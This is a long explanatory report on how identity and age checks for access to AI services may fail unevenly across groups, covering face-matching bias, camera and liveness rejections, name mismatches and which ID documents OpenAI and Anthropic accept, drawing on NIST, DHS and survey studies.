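Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. He made passport photos of them, then placed them in everyday scenes and degraded the pictures to resemble security-camera stills and video. On passport photos, the groups differed little in any system. On stills and video, Geradts found that every system falsely matched strangers of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry two to three times as often as average, and Europeans hardly ever.

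Selfies fall between these conditions. Geradts also measured how far a single calibration overstates the strength of a match for some groups and understates it for others. The groups at the extremes differed by a factor of about four on good everyday pictures and more than five on video. An identity check compares a selfie with a small printed portrait, so its gaps between groups are probably larger than the near-equality on passport photos suggests.

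Synthetic faces can introduce bias. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces from the first image generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Switching to a second generator halved the measured gap. Geradts therefore repeated the test on two collections of real faces, BFW and RFW, using six open systems. In the table, a value of 1 is the average false match rate for that collection.

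| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches in both collections, but the order of the other groups differed. Black faces had a below-average rate in BFW and the highest rate in RFW. If one vendor tested only on BFW and another only on RFW, they could honestly report opposite conclusions about whether their software has a problem with Black faces.

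Geradts also tried a correction that doesn't require knowing anyone's race. The software compares a face with 600 reference faces of mixed origin and takes the 100 highest scores. If these scores are high, the algorithm probably tends to confuse that person with others, so the software lowers their scores. On synthetic video, this cut the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12. It also cut false non-matches, in which the software rejects a genuine person, from 53% to 30%. A simpler version roughly halved the ratio on the real faces in RFW.

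The gap between women and men did not shrink on the synthetic pictures. Geradts tested at an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the maximum NIST allows for identity services, so the gains might differ at a realistic rate. Still, a vendor could add this correction to an existing system without retraining it or asking customers about their ethnicity.

### Could a language model match the faces instead?

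An AI company might want to use one of its own models to compare the two photos, since many chatbots now accept images. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models that accept images and text. They showed each model two faces and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to belong to the same person. They excluded one model from the analysis, which only ever gave two different scores.

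They scored the others by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Random guessing gives 50%. The best result on IJB-C, a collection of photos and video frames, was 5.1%, from FaceLLM-8B, the only model with special training on faces. Its rate on RFW was 29.5%. IJB-C has an average of about 20 images per person, while RFW has fewer than four, and on IJB-C the models could average their answers over all of a person's images. An identity check usually compares one selfie with one portrait, so RFW is the closer comparison.

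The group with the most errors also differed between the collections. On IJB-C, white people had the highest error rate with five of the eight models. On RFW, African faces had the highest rate with all eight, and FaceLLM-8B's error rate was 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian faces. The model with the smallest relative gap in false matches on RFW had an overall error rate of 49.2%, so its gap was small because it could barely match faces from any group.

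Öztürk and colleagues tested only small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and not the much larger ones that AI companies sell. Their results are a reason not to assume that a general model would be fairer than dedicated software. The study is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic uses a language model for this step.

### When a false match blocks a genuine applicant

In an ordinary identity check, a false match lets an impostor through but does no immediate harm to the real applicant. It can harm a real applicant if the company also searches for duplicates, using software to compare each new selfie with the faces of earlier applicants and find people who have opened a second account or returned after a ban. If the software wrongly matches Ana, the biologist from the first section, with someone the company banned last year, she may lose access even though her licence is genuine and her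 selfie matches it.

The risk of a false match grows with the number of stored faces. If the false match rate for one comparison is *f* and the company holds *N* faces, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, or about *N* × *f* when the result is small. With a rate of one in a million and a million stored faces, a new applicant has a 63% chance of matching at least one stranger. A company running such searches needs a far stricter threshold than it would for comparing a selfie with a licence, or an algorithm that adjusts for the size of the collection. Grother notes that some algorithms keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the collection grows.

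In another example from Grother, a collection holds 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate with one another is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from a second group, whose rate is 1 in 10 million. The example assumes that nobody matches across groups. If 1,000 new people from each group are searched against the collection, there are about 200 false alarms in the smaller group and 8 in the larger one. A person's risk thus depends on how many people from her group have already applied, as well as on the algorithm.

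Measured gaps in searches can be just as wide. On Grother's chart, a threshold that gave false alarms for about 1 in 500 Eastern European women gave them for 1 in 16 East Asian women in one result and about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men in another. In the 2019 tests on mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false alarms. But some algorithms had no detectable gap in searches, and NIST reports that the fairest were among the most accurate. A company searching for duplicates can avoid much of the problem by choosing its algorithm well.

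Face algorithms often score identical twins as the same person. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin, compared with 0.3% in East Asia. A duplicate search could flag the second twin to apply even if the algorithm had no racial bias.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face searches to spot shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that regulators found higher rates of false matches in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Staff confronted customers and sometimes expelled them. An AI company that blocks an account does less damage, but the person may have no way to learn that the cause was a false match with a stranger's face.

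It is unclear whether Persona or Yoti searches earlier applicants' faces for OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI has a reason to want such a search, because it limits each person to one account or organisation, and comparing document numbers would not reveal that someone had used both a passport and a driving licence. OpenAI could instead link the two documents by name and date of birth, which would avoid any gap in face matching but could confuse people who share a common name. In ChatGPT's age check, Persona deletes the images within seven days, so it would have few faces to search unless it kept the face templates.

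Human reviewers could catch some of these mistakes. Grother says that people may do better than software at telling twins apart and at using a small feature such as a mole to rule out a match, if the pictures are good. They do worse when they are tired or untrained, or when they look at faces from a group they rarely see. A reviewer who sees only the two photos and a high score may well agree with the software.

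### When software takes an adult for a minor

The selfie-only version of ChatGPT's age check does not match faces, so NIST's tables on matching errors do not apply to it. Its errors come from age estimation, in which an algorithm guesses a person's age from one photo.

NIST tests these algorithms separately. The August 2025 version of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers. Three are from Yoti, which handles age checks for Claude. None is listed under Persona's name, although Persona could use another company's algorithm. The report tabulates each algorithm's errors by demographic group and also examines skin type, eyeglasses and image quality.

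They give two kinds of average error. The mean absolute error measures how far the estimates are from the true age in either direction, while the mean raw error keeps the plus or minus sign. Suppose the software guesses half of one group three years too old and half three years too young, and everyone in another group three years too young. Both groups have a mean absolute error of three years, but the mean raw error is zero for the first group and minus three for the second. Adults in the second group are more likely to end up in teen mode, so the raw error is the better guide to who loses access.

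Error rates also depend on the cut-off. If a company that wants to keep out 17-year-olds requires an estimated age of 18, it will let in many who look 18 or older. It may instead require an estimate of 25 and send everyone below that to another check. NIST measures how many people aged 14 to 17 such a rule lets through and, separately, the burden on people who are old enough, which it calls inconvenience.

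The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to adults. The estimates for both groups have a standard deviation of three years. The average estimate is correct for group A and two years too low for group B.

| True age | Cut-off 18, group A judged too young | Cut-off 18, group B | Cut-off 25, group A | Cut-off 25, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16% | 37% | 91% | 98% |
| 25 | 1% | 5% | 50% | 75% |
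| 30 | Almost none | Almost none | 5% | 16% |

With a cut-off of 18, the bias mostly harms adults in their early twenties. With a cut-off of 25, nearly all 21-year-olds in both groups fail, so the gap at that age almost disappears, but a gap appears among people aged 25 and 30. A company that reported one pass rate for all adults would hide both effects.

Age estimates also vary from one picture to the next. Hanaoka and colleagues measure this variation across video frames, including frames in which the person turns their head. An adult whom the software judges to be 17 might therefore pass with another selfie, and so might an actual 17-year-old. Trying again is less likely to help someone whose face the algorithm consistently reads as too young. That person will usually need an ID, which sends them back to document validation and the face match, both of which can make errors.

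## Do cameras and liveness checks turn some people away more often?

Some do. In tests for the US Department of Homeland Security, one camera system failed far more often on people with dark skin, and most liveness checks that require the user to perform an action rejected older people more often than younger ones. The best systems had almost no gap. These failures occur before any algorithm compares a selfie with a licence, so false non-match rates do not include them.

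### How a camera can create a gap

Suppose Ana, the biologist from the first section, takes her selfie with a bright window behind her. Her phone sets one exposure for the whole picture, so the glare from the window leaves her face too dark. If Ana has dark skin, her face reflects less light, and the picture may lose the detail around her eyes and mouth that the software needs. Harsh light from the front can wash out very pale skin.

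Vemury and Sirotin (2022), in *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, found both faults in pictures from commercial face recognition cameras. Vemury leads Homeland Security's biometric research centre, and Sirotin works at the laboratory that runs its tests. They measured the facial skin of more than 1,000 volunteers with a colour meter, and the readings ran from 23 to 66 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The skin-tone patches on a classic chart for adjusting cameras run only from 36 to 65, so the chart gives engineers no reference for the darkest skin.

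Camera angle matters too. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) found that some systems gave taller people lower similarity scores, probably because of the camera's height. People holding a phone can choose the angle, which should remove this problem for most of them, but perhaps not for those who cannot easily raise an arm.

Many apps also take the picture automatically, but only after the software finds a face and checks that it is centred and large enough. If the software cannot find Ana's face, she never gets a score. She may give up, and a company that counts only completed attempts would have no record of her.

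### When the software cannot find a face

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, measured this failure on two camera kiosks for processing travellers, both already in limited use. Each of 624 volunteers stood in front of both. Kiosk A failed to get an acceptable picture of 2 people, and kiosk B failed with 44, or 7%. Kiosk B's failures fell unevenly:

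| Kiosk B failed to photograph | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| By race | White, 4.0% | Black, 9.4% |
| By sex | Women, 4.8% | Men, 9.6% |
| By age | 31 to 45, 4.4% | 61 and over, 11.3% |
| By eyewear | No glasses, 3.3% | Glasses, 15.4% |
| By headwear | Head uncovered, 4.6% | Head covered, 24.1% |

These groups overlap; for instance, older people are more likely to wear glasses. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The estimated failure rate was 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% for the darkest. Glasses, head coverings and age also raised the rate. Adding race and sex did not improve the model once it included measured skin lightness.

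Kiosk B found faces with an old method from OpenCV, a free software library. To test whether this method was to blame, Cook and colleagues ran it on kiosk A's pictures, which showed nearly every volunteer. It missed 8.4% of the faces. The modelled miss rate was 0.28% for the lightest skin and 24.34% for the darkest, although the second figure has a standard error of eight percentage points. A newer neural network found every face in the same pictures. Kiosk A's camera had therefore recorded enough detail of dark faces, and the misses came from the old software.

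On carefully posed portraits of the same volunteers, even the old method missed only 0.32%, so a vendor that tested its software on such portraits would have seen no problem. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), which runs Homeland Security's tests, told Maryland legislators that an algorithm test may not reveal that a camera fails to find people with darker skin.

A similar gap appeared in a prototype for TSA PreCheck, the faster security lane at American airports. Andrew Rice reported in MeriTalk that the prototype captured a face 88% to 97% of the time and succeeded less often for volunteers with darker skin. Homeland Security responded by adding a way for staff to take the picture manually.

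Both cases involve fixed cameras at travel checkpoints. Phone apps can use face-finding software from Apple or Google instead, and Cook and colleagues did not test Persona or Yoti. The size of the gap therefore can't be applied to identity checks for AI access.

### The rallies that compared systems by skin tone

Homeland Security began its Biometric Technology Rallies in 2018. Volunteers walk up to unattended cameras from various makers, and algorithms then try to identify the volunteers from the pictures. Because the cameras and the algorithms are separate products, researchers can change one while keeping the other the same.

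Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, used the 2018 rally to pair 11 camera systems with a single algorithm. People with lighter skin got higher same-person scores, and the size of the effect depended on the camera. Since the algorithm never changed, the differences between cameras must come from the pictures.

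Sirotin and Vemury extended the analysis to 148 camera-algorithm pairings from the 2019 and 2020 rallies, which had 422 and 560 volunteers respectively. For each pairing, they modelled how a person's score varied with traits such as sex, age, height, eyewear, race and measured skin lightness, and kept only the traits that improved the model. Skin lightness stayed in 61% of the models and race in 6%.

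Sex remained a factor in 46% of the models, with men scoring higher. When the researchers replaced the older reference photos with good ones taken on the same day, that share fell by more than half. Sirotin and Vemury suggest that women's appearance changes more over time. If they are right, identity checks could put women at a disadvantage, because the portrait on a licence may be years old.

A lower score prevents someone from getting access only if it falls below the threshold. In 2022 Vemury and Sirotin also reported that the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every skin-tone group. The median system fell below the rally's minimum for volunteers with darker skin, and the worst had a gap of ten percentage points. Skin tone affected scores in 85 of 158 pairings. Among volunteers who identified as Black, those with darker skin tended to score lower, but the researchers found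 no such relation among white volunteers. A vendor that reports one average for all Black applicants could therefore miss a gap among them.

Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* covers a later Homeland Security report in which 57% of the models showed lower scores for darker skin and 96% showed an effect of eyewear. MeriTalk's *DHS Report Facial Rec Results Promising Despite Tech Issues* reports that 575 volunteers used 40 pairings at the 2022 rally, and that some but not all of the pairings still had demographic gaps.

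Homeland Security has published results by skin tone for the rallies, at least in summary. People in these tests walked past fixed cameras, in a procedure meant for airports and borders. The results are good evidence that cameras can create a gap, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is with phone selfies.

### Selfies taken on ordinary phones

The department's Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration more closely resembled an online check. For its selfie track, 1,633 volunteers each took one controlled and one uncontrolled selfie on each of three recent phones. Sixteen vendors submitted software, and Biometric Update reported some of the results by demographic group without naming the vendors.

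The software first had to turn each selfie into a template. Of the 48 combinations of system and phone, 44 had failure rates below 1% in every demographic group with controlled selfies, and 41 did with uncontrolled selfies. The median error rate was zero in both conditions, but some combinations failed more often on men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin.

The face match then showed small gaps between groups. With controlled selfies, the median false non-match rate was highest for Black participants, at 0.35%. With uncontrolled selfies, it was highest for people aged 31 to 45, at 0.19%. The group with the highest rate changed with the type of selfie, which suggests that chance played a part in these differences.

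The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally repeated the selfie-to-document test with 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met all of the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update. Three vendors had false non-match rates above 50%, so their software turned away most genuine people. The published accounts contain no rejection rates by group, only the differences in extracting the ID portrait that the first section described.

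The rally also found that, on the median system, impostors demographically similar to the victim succeeded 11 times as often as random ones. Only seven of the 16 systems kept such false matches to an acceptable level. A company that raises its threshold to stop these false matches will also reject more genuine people.

### Older people and active liveness checks

Active liveness checks require the user to do something, such as blink, smile or turn their head, while passive checks analyse a photo or video without requiring any action. The "live selfie" that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for could involve either.

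Homeland Security's demonstration tested 21 liveness systems, six active and 15 passive. For the active systems, 661 volunteers used iPhones or Android phones. The passive systems analysed images that the organisers had already collected in good light with staff supervising. The department wanted vendors to aim for a 1% error rate on genuine people, with a benchmark of below 3%.

| Genuine people rejected | Active systems | Passive systems |
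|---|---|---|
| Median system | 15% | None |
| Worst system | 59% | 38% |
| Systems that met the 3% benchmark | 0 of 6 | 9 of 15 |

The comparison favors the passive systems because their pictures were better than those many people would take at home. It still shows how much an applicant's chances depend on the product. Active checks also took the six systems from 22 to almost 40 seconds on average.

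Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* only summarizes the results by group. Older users had significantly higher rejection rates in 10 of the 12 combinations of active liveness system and phone type. Differences by sex, race and skin tone were not consistent. For each demographic group, one or two of the 15 passive systems had a significant gap.

Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The 12 combinations are not independent, because they cover six systems and the same volunteers, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to chance. Older people may find it harder to follow timed instructions on a small screen, although the summaries do not identify what caused the errors.

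The lack of a consistent gap by skin tone is weaker evidence. If an active check rejects 15% of everyone and the tester compares two groups of 100 people, the measured rates could easily differ by as much as ten percentage points by chance. A test of 661 people can therefore detect the age gap and still miss a smaller gap between racial groups.

The same caution applies to tests with perfect scores. The *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs describes 148 diverse volunteers who submitted live selfies to the government's identity check, which accepted all of them as genuine. Even so, the true failure rate could be as high as 2%, or almost 10% for a group of 30 within that sample.

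The 2025 rally tested six active and 12 passive liveness systems. Biometric Update reported that two of the active and eight of the passive systems kept rejections of genuine users within the threshold, but its summary does not break the errors down by demographic group.

Only one of the 12 passive systems also met the threshold for stopping attacks. A vendor can reduce false rejections by making its check less strict, which can shrink a demographic gap. A small gap is less impressive if the check lets many fakes through, and a company guarding a powerful AI model would have reason to choose a stricter setting.

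Rejections at separate steps also add up in these tests. Vemury told NextGov that only 5% of the more than 3,000 system combinations in the demonstration verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

### Dim rooms and automatic capture

Applicants at home complete identity checks unsupervised. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested passive liveness checks without good light or a helper. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers had their selfies taken on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Nine commercial systems judged whether each picture showed a live person.

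Staff guided about half of the volunteers through two conditions, office lighting and near darkness. All of them also used an app that gave on-screen instructions and took the picture automatically in office-level light. In the table, a system meets the benchmark if it wrongly rejected less than 3% of people on every phone.

| Condition | Average rejected | Median rejected | Systems that met the benchmark | Typical system, by the statistical model |
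|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, staff guidance | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Low light multiplied the odds of a false rejection by about four, and automatic capture roughly doubled them. Some cases were much more extreme than these averages. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Across the nine systems, the choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor.

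The result for automatic capture is harder to interpret because the light in that condition was also warmer and came more from the front. The lighting, rather than the app, may have caused some of the increase.

Howard and colleagues recorded the volunteers' age, race and sex and measured their skin tone, but they did not report error rates by group, so the study does not by itself measure a demographic gap. The exposure problem suggests that dark skin may worsen the effect of low light, but these results cannot show whether it did.

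A gap could also arise even if the software treated everyone alike. Suppose that 10% of one group and 30% of another take their selfies in dim rooms, perhaps because the second group more often applies at night after work. At the modelled rejection rates of 5.4% in dim rooms and 1.4% otherwise, the check would reject 1.8% of the first group and 2.6% of the second. The 10% and 30% shares are invented, and nobody has published comparable figures for people who apply to use AI models. A gap would also arise if one group more often owned a phone that a system handles badly.

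### Faces that do not look or move as the software expects

A check that requires a blink will reject a genuine person who cannot blink. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes survivors of acid attacks in India who could not open bank accounts or buy SIM cards online because of injuries to their eyes. They had identity documents and could appear live on screen, and better face-matching software would not have helped. They took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which ordered alternatives in 2025.

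Facial paralysis or scarring can prevent a smile, and some people cannot turn their heads. Passive checks require no movement, but Che notes that they may analyse depth, skin texture or the way light from the screen reflects off the face. A skin graft or a rebuilt jaw could register as unusual in software trained on few such faces. Either type of check can also be hard for someone who cannot see the screen well enough to position their face, as the blind and low-vision users' forum post about Yoti showed.

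Face Equality International, a campaign group for people with facial differences, asked about such experiences in a survey for *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024). The 60 respondents were adults in eight countries, mostly the UK and the US, with facial differences such as burns, birthmarks, craniofacial conditions and reconstruction after cancer. 77% said their condition made their face look asymmetric, and 58% said it affected how their face moved or expressed emotion.

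Among those who had tried face recognition in banking or similar secure apps, 14% said it never worked for them and 21% said it worked every time. The figures were 12% and 27% for automatic passport gates, and 8% and 19% for unlocking a phone.

One participant could not open a bank account because an app "would not approve that I was human". Another had a job offer but could not upload identification through apps like Yoti's or the Post Office's, because they did not accept the person's face as real. This case is closer to AI access than the first, since Yoti also handles age checks for Claude. Being able to unlock a phone by face does not guarantee passing an identity check. A third participant's phone recognised their face, but a bank's own face check did not, so the person could not make transfers.

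The survey cannshow how often these checks fail. Participants volunteered through social media and campaign groups, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. With at most 60 responses, each person accounts for at least 1.7 percentage points. The survey also had no comparison group without facial differences, and participants often could not tell whether their face or an ordinary technical fault had caused a failure.

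Face Equality International noticed that people whose conditions change how their face moves seemed to report more trouble, and suggested that liveness checks might be why. It also saw signs of more trouble among people with skin conditions. It considers the data insufficient to confirm either pattern, and did not collect participants' age, sex or race. A scenario test that recruited people with facial differences could show whether these patterns are real. The Homeland Security results described above do not include separate figures for this group.

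### The UK passport photo checker

The British government introduced an automated photo checker for online passport applications in 2016, according to Biometric Update's *UK knowingly deploys biased facial recognition passport checking system*. The software checks whether an uploaded picture meets passport standards, much as an app checks whether a selfie is good enough to use. It does not match faces or confirm that anyone is present.

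Before launching its passport photo checker, the Home Office knew from its own research that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photo, but "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy". The BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin* describes how this emerged through a freedom of information request, which New Scientist reported in 2019. In one case, the checker mistook a young Black man's lips for an open mouth.

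In 2020 the BBC put more than 1,000 photos of politicians through the checker. PetaPixel's *UK Passport Photo Checker Shows Bias Against Dark-Skinned Women* (2020) gives the share whose pictures it judged to be of poor quality:

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 14% |
| Men | 15% | 9% |

The checker rejected dark-skinned women's photos more than twice as often as light-skinned men's. The gap between darker and lighter skin was eight percentage points among women and six among men. The politicians' photos were not taken for passports, so the rates for real applicants were probably different. The test is also too old to describe today's software.

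Applicants could override the checker's verdict and submit the photo anyway, so a wrong verdict did not have to stop anyone from getting a passport. One woman still objected, telling the BBC, "I shouldn’t have to celebrate overriding a system that wasn’t built for me". OpenAI's organisation verification has no such override.

Members of Parliament continued to ask about the checker. In response to a request for a review of how the algorithm handled ethnic diversity, the government said that extensive testing had optimised the algorithm and that the Passport Office would continue to develop the checker, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*. In May 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to prevent discrimination against people who wear turbans or other religious head coverings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Passports* (2025). The minister again pointed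 to extensive testing. Kiosk B's failures with covered heads show that the question was reasonable and that the answer would need to include error rates for people who wear head coverings.

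## Whose identity documents are refused?

A genuine ID can fail the document step because the software makes a mistake or because the company does not accept that kind of ID. The US Department of Homeland Security measured these mistakes in its 2025 rally and found that most vendors' software made many of them. But the test used IDs from only two US states, and the published results give no error rates by demographic group. It is easier to work out whom the document rules exclude, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs.

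### The Homeland Security document test

The seven systems in the rally's document track had to judge fakes that a Homeland Security investigations laboratory helped supply, as well as the Maryland and California IDs. The organisers set a minimum standard for each measure, as in the other tracks. They published the results in 2026 without naming the vendors.

Two vendors later identified themselves, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode was system 5, and Microblink's figures fit only system 6.

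| System | Genuine IDs rejected | Fake IDs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (apparently Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| 3 | Too many to meet the threshold | Just under 5.7% |
| 4 | More than 97% | More than 10% |
| 1, 2 and 7 | One met the threshold, two did not | Too many to meet the threshold |

Only system 6 met the thresholds for both kinds of error. System 4 had the strangest result, passing fewer than 3% of genuine IDs but more than 10% of fakes. A very strict setting can't explain this, because it would have kept the fakes out too. The software may have failed to handle these particular cards or the way the testers photographed them.

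The two best systems made opposite trade-offs. Out of 10,000 genuine IDs, Incode's software would reject 60 and Microblink's 315. Out of 1,000 fakes, Incode's would accept 138 and Microblink's 9. Microblink complains that some of its competitors put approving customers first and expose themselves to fraud. It has an interest in making this argument, but Incode's figures fit it. A company that chose Microblink for its lower fraud rate would turn away about five times as many genuine people as one that chose Incode.

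The organisers also counted system errors, in which the software fails to process a document. Microblink had no system errors and Incode had a rate of 0.03%, but system 3 failed so often that it missed the threshold. NIST's false rejection rate for documents excludes these failures. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards, instead defines separate rates for failures to capture a document and failures to extract the information on it.

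The published accounts of the document track do not name the phones or give results for passports, foreign IDs or cards in other scripts. The only evidence about demographic groups is still the uneven portrait extraction in the face-matching track. An earlier Homeland Security test of 12 document systems adds little because the department did not release detailed results.

Five of the seven vendors remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether Persona, which checks documents for both OpenAI and Anthropic, took part.

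### Gaps that come from the document itself

Document validation can produce a demographic gap even if the software never analyses the owner's face. Different groups carry different documents, and the software may handle some designs better than others. A vendor needs examples of each design to learn its layout and security features, and it will usually have more examples of a Californian licence than of an ID card from a small country.

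In a hypothetical example, software wrongly rejects 3% of common documents and 12% of rare ones. If 95% of applicants in group A carry a common document, but only 60% do in group B, which includes many recent immigrants, the software wrongly rejects 3.45% of group A and 6.6% of group B. To calculate the actual rates, a tester would need the error rate for each type of document and the mix of documents in each group. The rally provides a combined error rate for two states' IDs, and nobody has published the mix of documents among people who apply for AI access.

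Wear has a similar effect. A scratch across the barcode can stop the software from comparing its data with the printed text, and a rubbed portrait leaves less detail for the face match. The small printed portrait is a weak point even without much wear. Biometric Update reported that many systems had trouble extracting a face from the ID in the Homeland Security test that preceded the rally. People who carry a licence every day for eight years, or do manual work with it in a pocket, will presumably have a more damaged ID than people who keep a passport in a drawer.

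Old portraits mostly cause problems at the face match. Both AI companies refuse expired IDs, which limits how old a portrait can be. This prevents some false non-matches but turns away people whose only ID has expired.

### When the names differ

In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Chenchaohsun described trying to verify an organisation with a Taiwanese national ID card. The card was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English. Persona's check reported an "Identity Mismatch" and locked. The developer then changed the account to match the English name on a passport, but OpenAI's support staff said they could not reset the check or allow another attempt.

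Chenchaohsun suspected that the software had failed because of the difference in language, but had no access to the logs to confirm it. The developer also mentioned many similar reports on the forum, but forum reports cannot establish an error rate.

The suspicion is plausible because the software has to convert the characters on the card into the Latin alphabet before comparing them with the name on the account, and many names have several accepted spellings. The Chinese surname spelled Zhang in the system used in mainland China is often Chang on a Taiwanese passport, and Xu may be Hsu.

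A simple way to score the similarity of two spellings is to count the letters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other, divide by the length of the longer name, and subtract the result from 1. Persona does not publish its method, so this is only an illustration.

| Name on the account | Name read from the ID | Changes needed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine | Katherine | 1 of 9 letters | 89% |
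| Chang | Zhang | 1 of 5 letters | 80% |
| Hsu | Xu | 2 of 3 letters | 33% |
| Lopez | Smith | 5 of 5 letters | 0% |

If the software requires a similarity of 85%, Catherine passes and the two people with Chinese surnames fail, although all three have the same kind of harmless discrepancy. Short names are affected most because each differing letter lowers the score more. The company could lower the requirement enough to accept Chang, but Hsu would still fail, and the check would accept some strangers with similar names. A list of equivalent spellings would work better than a lower requirement.

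The last row could describe a woman who took her husband's name and has not yet replaced her licence. Allowing for spelling differences will not help her. She can open her account under the name on her ID, but if the provider also checks official records, they may have her new name. While she waits for a new licence, she may have only a temporary paper one, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts. Women would face this problem more often than men in countries where wives usually change their names.

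Transgender people can run into the same mismatch. The sex marker on their ID may also differ from the one in another record, and the portrait may predate a change in appearance, which could lower the face-match score. A person who has updated only some documents could fail with one ID and pass with another.

The Homeland Security document track cannot show how often either group fails. It measured whether software could tell genuine cards from fakes, but these applicants have genuine cards and fail when the cards are compared with something else. To measure these failures, researchers would have to recruit people who have recently changed their names and have them go through the whole check.

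### Which documents OpenAI and Anthropic accept

Both companies want the original, physical document, and their lists are nearly the same. The table covers OpenAI's organisation verification and Anthropic's identity check.

| Document | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Passport, driving licence, state or provincial ID, national ID card | Yes | Yes |
| Residence permit, employment authorisation card | Yes | Not among the examples it lists |
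| Expired ID | No | No |
| Mobile driving licence or other digital ID | No | No |
| Temporary paper licence or ID | No | No |
| Student card, bank card or employee badge | No | No |
| Scan, photocopy or screenshot | No | No |

OpenAI also requires the ID to show a full name, a date of birth and an unobstructed portrait. Anthropic requires a legible, undamaged card with a photo of the applicant.

A mobile driving licence is an official licence stored on a phone. Both checks refuse it, even though a state issues it just as it issues the plastic card. The checks rely on a photograph of the document, and a picture of a phone screen shows none of the physical security features that the software looks for. Someone could also edit the image on the screen. A later section discusses the different method a company would need to read a digital licence safely. Until companies adopt one, people who have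 stopped carrying the plastic card will have to find it.

The rule on expired IDs probably affects older people more than others, because someone who stops driving and has no plans to travel may let their licence and passport lapse. Expiry doesn't change the owner's name or date of birth, so an expired passport still identifies them. There are reasonable concerns about accepting one: the portrait is older, the design may be out of date, and criminals may find discarded documents easier to get. But these concerns apply more strongly to an ID that expired ten years ago than to one that expired last month. Neither company allows a grace period.

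OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps immigrants whose home-country passports are expired or unacceptable. A permit gives them a second document, issued by a government whose documents OpenAI probably recognises. Anthropic describes its list as common examples, so it may accept residence permits too, but applicants can't tell from the list.

### Who has no current photo ID?

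The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official identification. Most live in low-income countries in Africa and South Asia, and many are children. The figure is a poor guide to how many adults an identity check would exclude, because it includes children who would not be eligible anyway and omits adults whose only ID has expired or has no photo.

For the United States, Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer (2024) published more precise figures in *Who Lacks ID in America Today?*, a survey report from the University of Maryland and the voting-rights group VoteRiders. They estimated that nearly 21 million adult citizens had no current driving licence. The shares differed greatly by race:

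| Adult US citizens | No driving licence |
|---|---|
| Black | 18% |
| Hispanic | 15% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 13% |
| White | 5% |

Someone without a licence can still use a passport or a state ID card. Only about 1% of adult citizens, or 2.6 million people, had no current government photo ID. The racial gap in who can apply to OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore much smaller than the table suggests, at least among citizens. The survey did not cover noncitizens.

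Someone with both a licence and a passport can try the second document if the first fails, where the company allows another attempt. People without a licence lose that fallback. If 18% of Black citizens have no licence, more of them have only one document to offer, so a worn or unfamiliar card is more likely to leave them unable to verify their identity.

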